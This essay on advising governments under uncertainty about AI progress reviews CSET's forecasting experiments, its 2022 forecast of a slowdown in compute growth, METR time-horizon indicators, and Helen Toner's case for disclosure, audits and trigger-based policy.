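# Advice to governments that puts uncertainty about AI progress first

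## What uncertainty-first advice is and how to judge whether it helped

Uncertainty-first advice is policy advice that starts from how little anyone knows about future progress in artificial intelligence (AI), rather than from one predicted date. It recommends that governments fund better evidence about how fast AI is advancing, take steps that make sense on most views of the future, and decide in advance what would make them do more. They can do this without first settling when AI will match human professionals. In the United States, much of this advice comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. The obvious risk is that officials who hear that nobody knows what will happen may conclude that they don't need to act yet.

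Officials have to act on AI before experts agree on how fast it will progress, and forecasts differ by decades. A legislator drafting a bill in late 2026 has to choose effective dates, reporting rules and penalties, and an agency head has to request a specific number of staff.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, though definitions differ. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) traces his estimate from five to ten years in December 2025, to around 2030 in May 2026, to 2028 or 2029 now. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously, so officials have to judge how much of any such date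 is meant to persuade them.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives far later dates. It surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

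Definitions might explain some of this gap. The panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But Hassabis's standard is also strict. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he wants AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes testing whether a system trained on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity.

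The survey closed in May 2026, and some forecasters have since changed their forecasts sharply. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems, in 2027. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports his statement alongside several similar ones, but adds that even most people in his circle think the extreme risks are a few years away. Officials can't simply side with this cautious majority, because *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that experts and superforecasters had predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had predicted only slightly faster progress.

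### Forecasts, indicators and triggers

Kokotajlo's 2027 is a *point forecast*, a single predicted date or value. It is easy to plan against, but it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. A *probability distribution* assigns probabilities to many possible dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. They gave that assumption an 80% chance, so the overall chances are about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. (These figures are rough, because multiplying the median answers to two questions need not give any one person's forecast.) An official who remembered only "2050" would miss the roughly one-in-five chance that AGI arrives within thirteen years.

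A *scenario* describes one course of events in enough detail to plan for it, with or without a probability. Helen Toner, who heads CSET, described two in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), an interview with the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk. In one, AI stays "jagged", very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, and progress is slow enough for governments to experiment and adapt. In the other, an automated AI researcher makes ten years of progress in six months. Toner thought the fast case less likely, but conceded that it would leave a government no time to form a commission, publish its report and debate it in the next legislative session. This is a problem for advice that relies on study and measurement, because both take time.

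An *indicator* is an observable quantity that people track to tell which future is unfolding. A common one is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research nonprofit, measures it on software tasks. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes covered most of that expected increase.

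A *trigger* is an indicator value, set in advance, that requires a stated action or review once it is reached. For example, a law could require that, once any model completes eight-hour tasks 80% of the time, a named agency report within ninety days on whether the existing safety rules are still adequate. The median expert in the same survey expected that milestone by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The law would work whichever date proved right, as long as someone kept measuring how well models do these tasks.

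*Deep uncertainty* exists when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works or how likely its outcomes are. A dice game is uncertain, but not deeply, because everyone agrees on the odds. *AI R&D automation* is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that improve AI systems. Its effects are deeply uncertain because specialists disagree about whether each gain in speed will lead to another.

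Part of that disagreement comes from a *measurement gap*, a quantity that matters to a decision but that nobody yet measures well or publishes. Mother Jones reported a recent example. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so officials and other outsiders can't check the main support for that estimate. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion complained that the report left out too much, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is far more alarmed, also wanted much more concrete evidence than anyone has released.

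A *low-regret measure* is an action worth taking in most plausible futures; some authors call it a no-regrets action. Hiring engineers who can test AI models is an example, since a government would have use for them whether AGI came in 2028 or 2050. The same reasoning applies even if one expects fast progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an AI able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and concluded that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it assumes the decisive events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they do not.

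Finally, *deferral* means postponing a decision without a trigger, a deadline or a responsible office to bring it back up. Waiting with any of these in place is not deferral, and much of the argument about uncertainty-first advice depends on this distinction.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

CSET opened in 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years from the foundation Open Philanthropy. On its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation explained that it expected demands for government action on AI to become more frequent, thought the effects of such action would depend on details nobody could yet foresee, and wanted policymakers to have good advice when the time came. It also worried that security officials confused technological superiority with safety. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence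 community's research agency.

The same page shows that CSET's main funder had doubts about the whole project from the start, and that these were a version of the case for waiting. The funder thought the risks and benefits of advanced AI were so speculative in 2019 that it might be too early to give useful advice. It also thought the new centre might do harm by drawing officials' attention to AI and leading them to regulate too early.

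Open Philanthropy made two further grants in 2021, $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August, bringing its total to just under $102 million. CSET described the later increase as $42 million and put its total funds at more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. The funder's figures are the more reliable record of what it gave. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million. Open Philanthropy does not appear among the 2025 donors in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The investor Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, head that list, and Apple and Nvidia gave smaller sums.

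CSET writes mainly for people who make national security and technology policy in Congress, the Pentagon and the civilian agencies, and it briefs them in person. CSET says in its funding policy that it supplies data and analysis and does not advocate for policies, although its publications may include researchers' assessments of which actions would serve security. In practice, this work can be hard to distinguish from advocacy. Toner told ChinaTalk that since it began, CSET has sought out policymakers and worked with their teams on legislation. In 2025, three of its analysts argued in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, against a proposed ban on state AI laws.

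Toner was on CSET's founding team as director of strategy, after working on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, and later served for a time on OpenAI's board. *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) gives 2 September 2025 as the start of her term. CSET still called her interim director in April 2026 and now lists her as executive director. When ChinaTalk's host pointed out that CSET had never published an analysis naming 2027 as the year of AGI, she answered that its new work on the most advanced systems would not be "CSET predicts AGI in 2027" either. She did think it important to consider AGI on timescales soon enough to matter for policy, but said most of her staff do not share the AI safety community's preoccupation with AGI. The September 2026 titles in CSET's *Reports* support this, as they deal with chip smuggling, the semiconductor workforce and military AI. The pace of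 AI progress is a small part of what CSET studies, and its most direct treatment of the subject grew out of a closed workshop in July 2025 on AI systems that build AI.

### Five questions for judging a case

The record can partly show whether a piece of advice helped officials plan or gave them a reason to delay. Five questions cover most of what can be learned from the record.

1. *Did the advice name an action to take now?* "Monitor developments" does not count. A rule that companies must report certain incidents to a certain office does.
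2. *Did it set a trigger or deadline?* Without one, nothing obliges an official to return to the subject when conditions change.
3. *Did an office receive the task and money?* A recommendation addressed to "policymakers" in general lands on nobody's desk, and an agency with a new duty and no new budget will tend to neglect it.
4. *Did officials postpone a decision and give uncertainty as the reason?* Only the stated reason matters here, because it is the one they put on paper.
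5. *Did the promised measurement arrive?* If advisers ask for better data before stronger action, someone has to produce the data while the decision is still open.

Officials who postpone a rule still have a plan if they order a review for a fixed month and pay an office to carry it out. If they do neither, they have only deferred the decision. Advisers are also not to blame for every poor government response. They control whether their advice names an action and a trigger, but legislatures control the money, and companies hold much of the data, as the redactions in METR's report show.

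The questions test only whether officials could plan, and a well-planned rule can still be a mistake. Someone who shares Open Philanthropy's early worry about premature regulation could welcome a case of plain deferral.

### Why decisions are hard to trace to advice

Suppose a governor rejects an AI bill and says the technology is too uncertain to regulate. The governor may have read think tanks' advice and agreed with it, or may have acted because of cost, industry pressure or a coming election and cited uncertainty as the most respectable reason. The public statement would be the same in either case. People's views on when advanced AI will arrive also don't determine their views on regulation. Hassabis expects AGI within three years and still argues, as The Free Press Journal reported, that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The same article cites a report that he had warned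 of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raise safety standards.

Governments do act on evidence they know is thin. Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's founding fellows, went to the White House in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026), he recalled arriving with hypotheses about AI and computing power that he believed but could not prove to anyone. The administration still moved early on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. When a government acts on unproven hypotheses in one field but cites a lack of proof in another, uncertainty alone cannot explain the difference. The consequences of being wrong might help explain it, as might the strength of the opposing lobby.

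Careers like Buchanan's make it even harder to tell how much a think tank itself influenced policy. Saif Khan wrote studies of semiconductors at CSET, then joined the National Security Council and the Commerce Department. According to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, he helped build the export control regime there. His reports may have persuaded people who never met him, or the government may have gained an able official who would have made the same arguments even if he had never written them.

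Policymakers also influence CSET. Some of its research agenda comes from questions they send in, so a report that matches a later decision may reflect what officials already wanted to do. CSET's own account of its effect is of limited use. Its annual report credits the biotechnology team with "directly informing executive branch policy", which could describe either a recommendation that an agency adopted or a briefing that it heard and set aside. The report also thanks donors, which gives CSET a reason to choose such wording.

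Some cases offer better evidence, such as an order or statute that repeats an unusual recommendation, an official who names the source, or a budget line that appears soon after a report recommended it. The order of events alone is weaker evidence. Toner gave ChinaTalk an encouraging example from California, where a bitter public fight over an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 was followed in 2025 by a governor's panel, a report and a less controversial law. The state may have learned from its experts, or the governor may have already decided what kind of bill he could sign.

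## CSET's early forecasts and measurement studies, 2020 to 2022

CSET first responded to uncertainty about technology by trying to quantify it. Early in 2020, about a year after it opened, it launched Foretell, a public website where volunteers forecast trends in trade, visas, research funding and jobs. Over the next two years, its analysts also developed a way to track AI research through published papers and calculated how long developers could keep multiplying the computing power behind their largest models. Much of this work consisted of figures that later events could prove right or wrong, though none of it gave a date for AGI.

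### How Foretell worked

Nobody can score a forecast unless the question has a clear answer by a known date, and most of what officials want to know doesn't meet that test. For example, there is no agreed answer to "Will tensions with China rise?" A narrower question such as "What will US-China trade be worth in 2021?" can be scored, but its answer settles very little. Philip Tetlock, a co-founder of the team that won a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community's research agency, had suggested that forecasters answer clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes CSET's simplified, five-step version of his idea.

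The analysts first wrote scenarios for 2025. They combined two questions, whether US-China tensions would rise or fall and whether the American AI industry would boom or decline, and dropped one of the four combinations after experts told them it was unlikely. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise while the industry booms, and the Pentagon and the AI companies fall out. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the industry thrives on a remote, global workforce. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise, the economy weakens and AI companies come to depend on defence money. The analysts then broke each scenario into predictors, the near-term trends that would lead to it.

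The second step was to find metrics that approximate predictors such as "rising tensions", which nobody can observe directly. For tensions, the team chose the value of US-China trade, visas for Chinese nationals with extraordinary abilities, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. In the third step, the team gathered each metric's past values, showed them to the crowd and asked for forecasts. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters at the time, mostly graduate students in relevant fields.

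The fourth step compared the crowd with a formula. A standard statistical method, exponential smoothing, extended each metric's history into the future and gave a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the next value should fall if the past is a good guide. The team called the gap between the crowd and the formula the *trend departure*:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ width of the 95% interval

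For trade in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, and dividing the gap by that width gives a departure of about 0.9 in the direction of less trade. The interval extends half its width on either side of the projection, so any departure above 0.5 falls outside it. Dividing by the width also lets an analyst compare a steady metric with an erratic one. Actual trade in 2019 was only $109 billion below its projection, but the departure was larger, at 1.5, because the earlier record was so steady that the interval was just $71 billion wide.

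Finally, the team averaged the departures. The four tension metrics scored 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, for an overall predictor score of 0.6. If trade counted for half the total and the flights for a tenth, the score would be 0.8. Page and colleagues did not compute a score for each scenario, because every further choice of weights would have added error. They concluded from the separate predictors that the world was moving away from "Virtually Integrated" and that the other two scenarios were close. Yet the largest departure by far was 5.2, for remote software engineering jobs, and it pointed towards "Virtually Integrated". Someone who thought remote work mattered more than military research budgets could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

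Page and colleagues wrote that the best policies hold up in all the scenarios, but that this robustness requires trade-offs, so policy should lean towards one scenario as it becomes more likely. Officials who disagreed about which scenario was coming might still agree on how to respond to each, and constant monitoring would show them which one was emerging. This is most of the argument for indicators, and Page and colleagues made it five years before CSET's workshop on AI systems that build AI. But they did not specify a value of the trend departure at which anyone would have to reconsider a policy.

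### Did the crowd beat the formula?

Once 16 of these metric questions had resolved, CSET compared the crowd's forecasts and the formula's projections with the actual results. For trade in 2020, the formula projected $635 billion and the crowd $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The crowd expected too steep a fall, but its error of 0.3 interval-widths was smaller than the formula's 0.5. Across all 16 metrics, the crowd's mean error was 0.28 and the formula's 0.54. The crowd did better on nine metrics and worse on two, and CSET called the other five ties.

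CSET told readers to treat this result with caution. Sixteen is a small sample, the forecasts covered periods of different lengths, and some questions stayed open after the forecast period had begun, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer. Where that risk looked greatest, CSET recalculated with earlier forecasts and found no material difference. About half of the advantage also came from two metrics that changed a lot, remote software jobs and the share of visas going to Chinese nationals. People who had lived through the first months of the pandemic could guess that remote work would jump, which a formula based on earlier years could not. That is a real strength of human forecasters, but it is weak evidence of how they would do in a calmer year.

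The formula was also a weak baseline. An official choosing whom to consult would want to know whether the crowd beats specialists, which Page and colleagues had planned to test but had not yet tested. CSET did use the crowd to help judge a dispute among experts over the future of the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley. In *Just Released CSET Paper*, Page (2022) announced a study that split the dispute into measurable parts and put them to Foretell's forecasters.

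### From Foretell to a closed archive

CSET gave up the platform at the end of that month. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022) told Foretell's more than 2,000 forecasters that it had joined INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk), a larger programme at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security. Open Philanthropy's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms* lists $7.99 million in funding for the programme over two years. INFER ran a public site and, according to RAND (2024), aimed to add classified government sites.

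RAND, a large policy research organisation with many government clients, took over INFER in February 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. By then RAND's president was Jason Matheny, CSET's first director. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform* records a gift of $3.4 million over two years from Open Philanthropy in August 2024. Matheny could spend the money as he chose, and he put it into the platform. The project had three host organisations in about four years, and Open Philanthropy supported all three.

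The initiative has now closed. RAND has replaced its site with a read-only archive, which lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions but gives no date or reason for the closure. It closed some time after May 2025, when RAND (2025) still hoped to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting operation on policy questions. A lack of funding is a plausible explanation. The two-year gift would have run out around August 2026, and Open Philanthropy, now renamed Coefficient Giving, announced in February 2026 that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, in a note on its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools. Neither organisation's notice links the closure to the end of the fund, so this remains a guess. RAND has not rejected forecasting altogether. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro,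 2026) recommends it as a supplement to intelligence analysts' existing methods, while other RAND researchers, after reviewing forecasts of AGI, advise planning by triggers.

There is little evidence that officials used the forecasts. Russell had promised that US policymakers would define INFER's questions and that the answers would directly support policy guidance and decisions about resources. In its review of the initiative's first year, RAND (2024) cited one unnamed "U.S. government stakeholder". The crowd made forecasts for this stakeholder about security crises abroad and China's AI technology, to make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events. RAND's own researchers also asked the crowd about China's ability to build advanced chipmaking machines, and one of them expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". These requests show demand for the forecasts,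 but RAND named no decision that a forecast changed. Such decisions may exist, since work for security agencies often stays secret, but a programme that depended on grants had good reason to publicise any success it was free to discuss.

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an essay by a successful forecaster, argues that this kind of result is to be expected because enthusiasts start with the tool and ask how it might improve decisions, when they should start with a problem and look for whatever solves it. INFER had tried something close to this by asking policymakers what they wanted to know. This had no visible effect, perhaps because officials who ask a question haven't committed to act on the answer. If an agency learns that some event has a 63% chance, and nobody has said what the agency would do at 40% or at 80%, it can easily note the number and do nothing.

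### What to count

Alongside its Foretell forecasts, CSET tried to give officials a better view of the current state of AI. In *Measuring AI Development*, it proposed a way to monitor AI research continuously, where the government had tested AI only occasionally. CSET used bibliometrics, the counting of papers and citations, to track where researchers' attention was going. The data came from its Map of Science, a database that groups scientific papers into clusters of related research, and included preprints, which researchers post before peer review, because AI moves too quickly to wait for journals. CSET also looked more closely at each subfield's benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare their systems, to see whether the systems were improving.

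CSET tried this on re-identification (recognising the same person on different cameras), speaker recognition and image synthesis. It described the result as a prototype and said it was not trying to forecast. An earlier intelligence programme, FUSE, was far more ambitious. It ran from 2010 to 2017 and tried to detect emerging technologies automatically from papers and patents in many languages.

A more basic limitation is that bibliometrics can only count published research. In 2021 that included much of the important work in computer vision. But bibliometrics would miss a company that trained a much stronger model and kept the details secret, which is the case that matters most to anyone worried about sudden progress.

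Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, made the broader argument for government monitoring. Jess Whittlestone was then at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic. They compared AI with the economy, which governments could not manage without regular inflation figures. For AI, governments relied on expert panels, which were slow to convene and met only after someone had noticed a problem. Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to continuously analyse deployed systems for harm, track research, and judge how mature AI had become in fields such as medicine or cyber defence.

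Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018 the *Gender Shades* project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, tested more than a hundred systems and found large disparities between demographic groups. Each study covered a single point in time, though vendors update their products constantly. A government that repeated such tests continuously could see whether a product still met the rules, and it could publish rankings that pushed companies to improve without any new law. Whittlestone and Clark also thought governments should run this work themselves, even if they hired outsiders for parts of it. Government staff would learn skills that other departments could use, and the measurements would fit the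 decisions officials had to make.

They made three predictions about what would happen over the coming years if governments did not do this:

- Companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy harmful systems, and governments would have no tools to respond.
- The gap between what companies knew and what governments knew would widen until some deployment took policymakers by surprise, and hurried, badly informed laws would follow.
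- Private interests would fill the gap with measurement schemes that suited business better than the public.

These predictions are hard to grade, because Whittlestone and Clark gave no dates or quantities, and governments have since built some of the capacity they asked for. The prediction of a widening information gap has held up well in at least one respect, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report show. The third prediction fits less well because METR is not an industry body, though it could measure only what Anthropic let it see.

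The proposal would not have closed that gap even if a government had adopted it in full. Whittlestone and Clark said in a footnote that they did not want governments to seek more access to companies' information than an ordinary customer could expect. That limit made the idea easier to accept in 2021, when papers and products revealed a lot about what the leading laboratories could do. But it excluded the systems that companies use internally before release, which are the ones AI R&D automation depends on.

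Catherine Aiken, who had helped to write *Future Indices*, testified as CSET's director of data science before the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the federal government. She said that papers, citations, patents, benchmarks and investment had come to define progress in AI, although they were only steps towards it. The country wanted research to become useful products safely, she said, but nobody measured that well. The government could not count its own grants for AI research without special methods, because agencies had no common definition of AI and no central record of awards. CSET tried to do so for a sample of American universities and found, preliminarily, that AI made up a small share of federally funded research and that the share had not grown between 2014 and 2019.

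Aiken asked agencies to put their grants on a public dashboard and suggested many other measurements, including AI incident reports, surveys of which organisations use AI, the number of audits, and public attitudes. Most of these concern how AI spreads through society. They would help an official find out whether hospitals were using AI safely, but not whether AI research was about to speed up. *Measuring AI Development* and her testimony both named measurements worth taking, but neither specified a decision that would depend on the results.

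### The forecast of a slowdown in computing

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the computing power, or "compute", used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is about an 11.5-fold increase each year. CSET's *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) concluded that this growth could last a few more years at most and might already have ended.

Their argument starts from a price. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, where one petaFLOPS-day is the work of a computer that performs a thousand trillion calculations a second for a whole day. On Google's rented AI chips this cost about $450. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of 2020, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, so its training would have cost around $1.65 million on those chips at full efficiency. (Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was probably nearer the truth, and kept their prices low so as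 not to exaggerate.) By the end of 2021 the trend called for a model of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, at more than $450 million. From there, with prices constant, they calculated when the cost of a single model would pass some famous sums:

| Comparison | Cost | Date the trend would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
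| Apollo programme, one year at the same share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Entire US economy, one year | US GDP | June 2026 |

The arithmetic is correct. A cost of $450 million that doubles every 3.4 months reaches $3.5 billion in ten months and $450 billion in just under three years. Cheaper computing would have delayed the last date only slightly. It would move to November 2026 if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

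Lohn and Musser reached a similar conclusion from the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, which they thought was probably too high. Even at that rate, by the end of 2025 the trend would have required a single model to use every such chip in the world for three years. The largest models also no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split them up. One model announced in 2021 ran on 4,480 chips, with each copy spread over 280 of them, and the traffic between chips slowed the computation. Lohn and Musser called this engineering problem arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

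Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trendline predicted for its release date. They also reported that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the landmark model of 2012. That is growth of a little over five times a year, less than half the rate in OpenAI's trend. A calculation from two models is crude, but later figures agree with it. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, put the increase at 350 million times in 13 years, or about 4.5 times a year. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated growth of roughly five times a year.

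Even growth of five times a year multiplies compute by 625 over four years, whereas Moore's law, the old rule that a chip's power doubles every two years, would multiply it by four. But the slower growth delays the date when one model would cost more than US GDP. Lohn and Musser had varied the price of compute, which moved that date by months. If one starts from their cost for GPT-3 and assumes growth of five times a year at constant prices, the date moves to around 2030. The slower trend therefore left developers room for several more generations of much larger models.

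Lohn and Musser wrongly expected progress to depend far more on efficient algorithms and specialised systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, than on massive increases in compute. They suggested that GPT-4 was late because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for commercial products. OpenAI released GPT-4, a general-purpose model, in March 2023, fourteen months after their paper. They had estimated that a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would cost about $200 million to train, which a large company could easily afford, so their own figures left more room for scaling than their conclusion suggested. Nobody outside OpenAI can properly compare that estimate with GPT-4, because OpenAI never published the model's size or training compute. Lohn and Musser had met this problem in 2021, when the developers of another large model did not report how long they had trained it.

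They gave officials three pieces of advice. The government should invest in AI education and admit more skilled immigrants, because improving algorithms depends more on people than on chips. The planned National AI Research Resource, a federal programme to support researchers, should provide training as well as computing time. And officials should encourage the owners of large models to give vetted outside researchers access, so that a few rich organisations do not control the field. Most of this is low-regret, since a country would want more AI researchers whether or not compute kept growing. But the suggestion that policy should attract talent "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power" depended on the forecast. An official who followed it in 2022 might have given too little weight to compute just as companies were about to buy far more of it.

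CSET continued the theme in *Summary of Scaling AI*, which described demand for the largest models as slowing, and in *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, which drew on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers to question whether compute was the main bottleneck. The survey bears more on whether officials should treat compute as a policy lever than on how fast compute grows. Lohn and Musser had already drawn the trendline and estimated what the next models would cost, so they could have protected readers against the error in *AI and Compute* with one more sentence. It could have advised officials to revisit the advice if any developer trained a model above a stated number of petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2023, and to require developers to report how much compute they used.

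## Helen Toner's case for governing AI without predicting it

Part of Lohn and Musser's advice depended on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Two years later Helen Toner, then CSET's director of strategy, argued that officials could govern AI even though nobody can predict it well. She set out the argument at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2024, in *How to Govern AI* (Toner, 2024). It runs roughly as follows:

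1. Nobody fully understands how today's AI systems work. Engineers can look inside a neural network, but they find up to trillions of numbers that the network adds and multiplies, and they have no good way yet to tell what all of them are doing.
2. Experts don't agree on what intelligence is, so they disagree about where AI is going and how fast. The Wright brothers didn't know how to build a plane, but everyone knew what it meant to fly.
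3. It is therefore hard to predict what AI will do next, or even to know everything it can do now.
4. People already use AI everywhere, so governments can't wait for things to become clearer.
5. Governments should therefore choose policies that work without a prediction.

Toner used ChatGPT as an example of the confusion. Researchers used to sort AI into narrow systems, trained for one task, and AGI. ChatGPT fits neither group because it can write code and poetry but can't do everything a person can. A law that relied on this division in 2021 would have been out of date within two years. On the Lawfare podcast, Toner also described policymakers who call five experts and get five different answers about which problems to worry about and how to fix them.

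Bloomberg Government's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies* (2024) reported the policies Toner drew from this argument. She wanted companies to be required to disclose what they are building, what their systems can do and how they manage the risks, and she wanted outside auditors to check their work. OODA Loop reported that she also wanted companies to collect data on incidents such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, much as investigators do after plane crashes.

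Governments would lose little by taking these measures, and officials would gain some of the knowledge they lack. But crash investigators can take an aircraft apart to find the component that failed, and Toner's first premise is that nobody can yet do this with a neural network. Incident reports also arrive after the harm, so they help most with failures that are frequent and small. Disclosure and audits could come before the harm, but only if they cover more than released products. A later Lawfare article on government review of new models warned that rules aimed at deployment miss the systems companies use internally, where some of the most serious risks may arise.

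### Three disputes about where AI is going

A year after the TED talk, in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025), Toner divided the experts' disagreement into three questions: how far the current approach can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether AI will remain a tool. She left out the date of AGI and the probability of catastrophe because she thought arguments about them were less productive.

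The current approach is to train large models to imitate text and other data, a stage called pre-training, and then train them further. Its defenders can point out that the last ten to fifteen years of progress came from small and medium-sized improvements, so AI may not need a great breakthrough now. Researchers inside the companies also thought they had several methods, such as training models to reason, that would keep improving with more computing power. Sceptics answer that models still make things up, don't detect their own mistakes, and fail too often to be trusted with complicated work. Models also can't learn a job over several months as an employee does, since they have little to draw on beyond their training data and what the user has just given them.

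Toner used METR's time horizons to show how both sides read the same data differently. The length of tasks that models could complete half the time was doubling every seven months, which pointed to month-long tasks by 2030. But a system that fails half the time isn't much use, and METR's tests contained only isolated software and reasoning problems.

The complaint about success rates is now much weaker. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculated that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years if horizons kept doubling every 170 days. Mythos's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which METR added in May 2026, fits that trend. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take just under six more doublings, or until early 2029 at the same rate. Redwood's analyst was not confident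 about extrapolating that far. Still, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, which criticized this kind of reasoning, now carries a 2026 note from its writer conceding that it seems to have been wrong.

Redwood also took GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pre-training than from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. So the sceptics had a point about pre-training, but progress continued by other means. METR's numbers can't be used to answer the objection about learning on the job, because each test is self-contained. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small AI tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts, and concluded that models lacked some fundamental capabilities that human work requires. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also still has doubts, and discusses the limits of mainstream approaches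 in Manyika and LeCun (2026).

The idea that AI could improve AI is about sixty years old. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, argued that a machine better than people at everything would be better at building such machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". By May 2025 Toner could cite modest signs that AI was helping to improve AI. Google had used its language models to speed up the training of a Gemini model by 1%. Ajeya Cotra's informal conversations with researchers suggested that AI tools made junior staff 10 to 150% more productive and senior staff 2 to 30%. The lead engineer of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said that Claude had written about 80% of its code. If all these figures are right, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research.

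Toner listed several possible bottlenecks. People have to check the AI's work for errors, AI may lack the judgement to choose good research questions, and some ideas need slow experiments or real customers. The philosopher Toby Ord goes further in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thinks progress might flatten off even if AI could replace the full range of human research skills. METR later estimated that development at Anthropic had very roughly doubled in speed, which suggests a much larger effect than Toner's figures for senior staff. But even a doubling isn't an explosion unless each gain leads to another, and CSET took up the question of whether that happens in its July 2025 workshop.

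The view of AI as a tool comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who think people can and should remain in control of it. Toner called this a very reasonable starting point, since almost all AI systems then worked that way. If it stays true, officials can concentrate on who uses AI and for what, and worry much less about the AI's own goals. But she noted that developers grow AI models by adjusting billions of numbers until the result seems to work, while phone makers assemble parts they understand. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to build systems that carry out long, complicated tasks with little supervision. Toner offered a middle position, in which AI resembles a market or a bureaucracy, because it makes sense to ask what these are optimising for even though neither is a mind.

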